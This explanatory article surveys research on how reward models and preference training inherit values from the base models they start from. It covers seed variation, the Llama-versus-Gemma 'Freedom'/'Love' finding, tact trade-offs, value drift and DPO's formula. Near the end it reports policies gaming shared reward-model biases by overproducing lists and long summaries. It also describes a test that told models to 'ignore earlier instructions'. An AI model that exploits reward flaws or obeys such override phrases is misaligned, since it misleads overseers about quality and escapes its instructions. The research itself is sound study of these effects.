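In the earlier example, any weights for accuracy and confidence of tone that add up to 1 fit the training pairs perfectly. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If both start at zero, each ends at 0.5. If accuracy starts at 0.6 and confidence at zero, they end at 0.8 and 0.2.

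The representation that pretraining produces also affects which values are learned. If one point of confidence changes its entry in the representation by 3, while one point of accuracy changes its entry by 1, the influence of confidence grows nine times as fast as that of accuracy. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, gives all weights steps of about the same size, which reduces the factor from nine to three.

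| Training | Reward per point of accuracy | Reward per point of confidence | Hesitant truth beats confident falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Accuracy starts at 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65% |
| Confidence entry three times as large, gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31% |
| The same, with Adam | 0.25 | 0.75 | 38% |

All four reward models give the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning a training pair.

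### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this kind of variation in 2023. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with different random seeds setting the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained every copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

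On new comparisons from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the average accuracy was 65.8% at the smallest size and 71.4% at the largest, and the standard deviation among the 25 was at most 0.8 percentage points.

Their choices differed much more. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, compared with 94% for random picks. This held at every model size, for both summaries and an assistant's replies. Some of the differing picks were probably near-ties, but not all. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the picked answers much lower scores than the model that had picked them. Models that shared its pretraining gave them higher scores than those from other runs did, so part of the error came from pretraining. The centring penalty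 makes prompt offsets an unlikely explanation for these gaps in scores.

Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. As the policy changed, its answers became less like those that labellers had compared, and the reward models disagreed more about how to rank them.

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different errors, but it doesn't remove errors they all share. With the largest reward models, the summaries that a single model scored highest beat those of the untuned policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger model trained on the same preference data, which may have inflated all three figures, but averaging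 also did better on this task when a separate language model was the judge.

Reward models can score the same answer differently even when they differ only in their last layer. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 comparisons, froze its network, and then trained ten separate last layers on the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, which is a standard deviation of about 2 to 4 points. A gap of only one point between two answers corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one.

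The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied from layer to layer, so the ten layers did not differ only by offsets. They may have differed partly in scale, which changes the gaps without changing any ranking. The random starting weights are another likely cause, because the layers were trained for only half a pass over the data and a frozen network leaves some directions untrained.

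### Love or freedom

Differences between random seeds follow no obvious pattern. But in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' values differ systematically depending on which company's language model the developers started from.

Their method uses prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A one-word answer is often a single token, so a researcher can score every token in the vocabulary and list the highest and lowest. Christian and several of the same colleagues introduced this search in 2025 and applied it to ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants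 of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently two reward models ranked the tokens.

The 2026 study measured the difference with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words of agency, which concern individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and words of communion, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The study scored only the dictionary's nouns to keep the scoring manageable, but it used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

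Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did when the prompt asked for the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so Llama-based models don't simply give agency words higher scores whatever the question.

The difference is medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and it is relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their top answers. In a search of the tokens shared by both vocabularies, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

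A second dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The two groups of reward models differed on all five when asked for the best thing, but only the difference on care clearly reversed when they were asked for the worst. Gemma-based models, for instance, ranked loyalty words higher than the other group did on both questions. That could reflect a general tendency to score such words highly rather than a difference in values.

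The ten public models are not a controlled comparison. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The developers of the ten models also used different data and methods.

### Back to the language models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

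They also compared the language models over their whole shared vocabulary, using the same kind of implied reward as DPO. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, then $\log(q/p)$ acts as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw logarithm gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a token's probability is one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, its log ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 50% has a log ratio of only 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log ratio by the average probability:

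$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,\big(\log q - \log p\big).$$

The word now scores 0.48, and the rare token scores about 0.000003. The weighted score was checked on a version of Gemma trained to answer with ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and it recovered all ten.

For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion. The gap usually grew with the size of either model. Part of this growth may come from the weighting, since the gap also widens if larger models concentrate more probability on one word.

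### Identical training from different starting points

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept everything else the same, including the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss and the training settings.

In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model did the opposite, scoring "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

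They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. If the gap had come from an invariance of the loss, no amount of data would have narrowed it. The comparisons therefore do contain information about these words, and the starting model determines what a smaller dataset leaves uncertain.

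A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, did not follow this pattern. It favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap to the others did not narrow, and may have widened, during training on the 77,000 comparisons. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset.

Two public reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights, which may also limit how far a reward model can move from its starting point.

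Labellers mostly compare full replies to ordinary requests, so the scores for one-word answers such as "Love" and "Freedom" show how a reward model extrapolates far from its data. Christian and colleagues point out that searches for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens had given similar results in 2025. But they infer the effect on assistants from the top-scoring tokens and did not train policies to measure it. A reward model might rank "Love" and "Freedom" differently and still score two pages of career advice in the same way.

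The controlled runs also used only models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, and the account of how the gap changed during training is based on one prompt. The public models and the 21 pairings suggest that larger models differ as well, but they don't show how much preference data it would take to remove the differences.

### Blunt or kind?

Evidence about trained policies comes from a test of tact. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, described scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake. The model learns what the speaker really thinks, from one to five stars, and chooses one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". A theory of polite speech from cognitive science assumes that the speaker maximises

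$$U = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}}U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}}U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}}U_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

where the three terms stand for being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. Murthy and colleagues estimated the weights $\omega$ from each model's choices.

They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model). The weights the policies gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback increased the weight on being informative and HH-RLHF the weight on being kind, as expected from what each dataset rewards. But the Qwen-based policies gave more weight to being informative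 than the Llama-based ones throughout, and training on the same data did not remove this difference.

The choice between DPO and PPO mattered less in this study. That comparison is weak because every PPO run used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets. The estimated weights also depend on the theory of polite speech, which psychologists developed for people.

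### The same comparisons, different algorithms

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between algorithms. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They call the change in each stance's share during training a value drift.

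Supervised training on example answers, which comes before preference training, had a large and early effect. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

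Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the stances less. On climate change, support still rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, so Bhatia and colleagues' description of the effect as minimal is too strong for some topics. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style.

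To remove this limitation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the supporting one as preferred. On immigration, support then changed by 0 points with PPO, 15 with SimPO and 53 with DPO. When they reversed the labels, PPO again had little effect. DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, which had previously been rare in its answers.

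With full coverage and the same reward, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimal policy, so a difference this large must come from how the methods work in practice. The verdicts in this dataset all favour one side, so DPO keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while PPO balances a finite reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Weakening that penalty made PPO drift more, so the result depends on both the settings and the algorithm. The measure is also coarse, because it counts opposing immigration on economic grounds the same as opposing it on cultural grounds.

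### Why a balanced dataset may not restore balance

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the opinions in the training data. They chose survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They then built training sets in which the share of examples following the first group ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and used them to train three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They started with supervised training for all the models, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers), or both.

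Most of the models ended up more one-sided than their data. If 70% of the examples followed one group, the model typically sided with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. The effect was strong after supervised training alone or when DPO came last, but weaker when GRPO came last. Training with written-out reasoning also reduced it. On questions the training data did not cover, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly.

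They also tried to undo a model's existing lean. A second round of supervised training on roughly balanced data restored an even split from every starting point, but DPO on balanced data left the lean almost unchanged.

DPO's formula explains this. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and a share $s$ of the verdicts favours A. Supervised training on answers in the same proportions is at its best when A has probability $s$. DPO's loss is lowest when

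$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With evenly divided verdicts the last factor is 1, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratio. The table shows the probability of A for a model that starts at 90%:

| Share of data for A | Supervised training | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
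| 40% | 40% | 86% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 0.2% |

The formula also explains DPO's one-sidedness. From an even start with $\beta = 0.1$, a 70% majority in the data leads to a probability above 99.9%. The formula does not explain why supervised training also exaggerated majorities, since a model that fit the data perfectly would reproduce them. Liu and colleagues ruled out one simple cause, counting only each model's most likely answer, because the pattern remained when they used the full probabilities.

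Models that expressed similar opinions in their ordinary answers could still react differently to pressure, depending on the order of their training. Liu and colleagues instructed models that leaned Democratic to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican majority's answer. Among models with two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the start and 2% for those that had first leaned Republican.

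A lean can also pass from one model to another when the training data contains no comparisons or opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on these answers. In every case, the smaller models took on some of their teacher's lean, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. Since strong models now write much of the data for post-training, a developer may train values into a model this way without noticing.

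### Does pretraining fill the gaps sensibly?

Pretrained models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they might fill the gaps in preference data much as a thoughtful person would. The gaps would then do little harm. Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues give this view some support. Their reward models ranked about 70% of new pairs correctly, which they could not have done by extending the training verdicts at random, and larger models did better.

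If pretraining reliably led to the right extension, models with different starting points should agree on new cases. When two reward models pick different answers from the same 16, at most one has picked the best, unless there is a tie. So if they differ more than half the time, more than a quarter of their combined picks are not the best available. The loss in quality may be small if the top answers are nearly equally good. But the models in that experiment differed only in their random seeds, a much smaller change than starting from another company's model.

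Agreement among reward models would not be enough, because they can share the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants using five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the five, and with the average of all five, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so labellers showed no overall preference for them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was the models' average score, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. In both cases, pretraining and architecture led the models to overvalue the same features.

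Increasing model size did not eliminate the problem in the models tested. The disagreement between pretraining seeds persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and the difference between Llama and Gemma in the pairings by Christian and colleagues grew with size. Neither result covers the largest models of 2026.

The controlled runs give some reason to doubt that the difference between base models is harmless, even though "Love" and "Freedom" are both reasonable answers. More preference data moved the Gemma-based model towards agency and the Llama-based model towards communion. This suggests that the labellers' preferences lay somewhere between the two, and that the base models differed from them in opposite directions. However, training might pull extreme rankings towards the middle whatever the labels. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model means choosing values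 as well as performance.

A more direct test would be to ask the original labellers to judge the pairs on which equally accurate reward models disagree. If the labellers were evenly split or indifferent, the choice of base model would matter little to them. If they mostly agreed, their judgments would show which base model had led to better predictions of their preferences on these pairs, and developers could add the newly labelled pairs to the training data.
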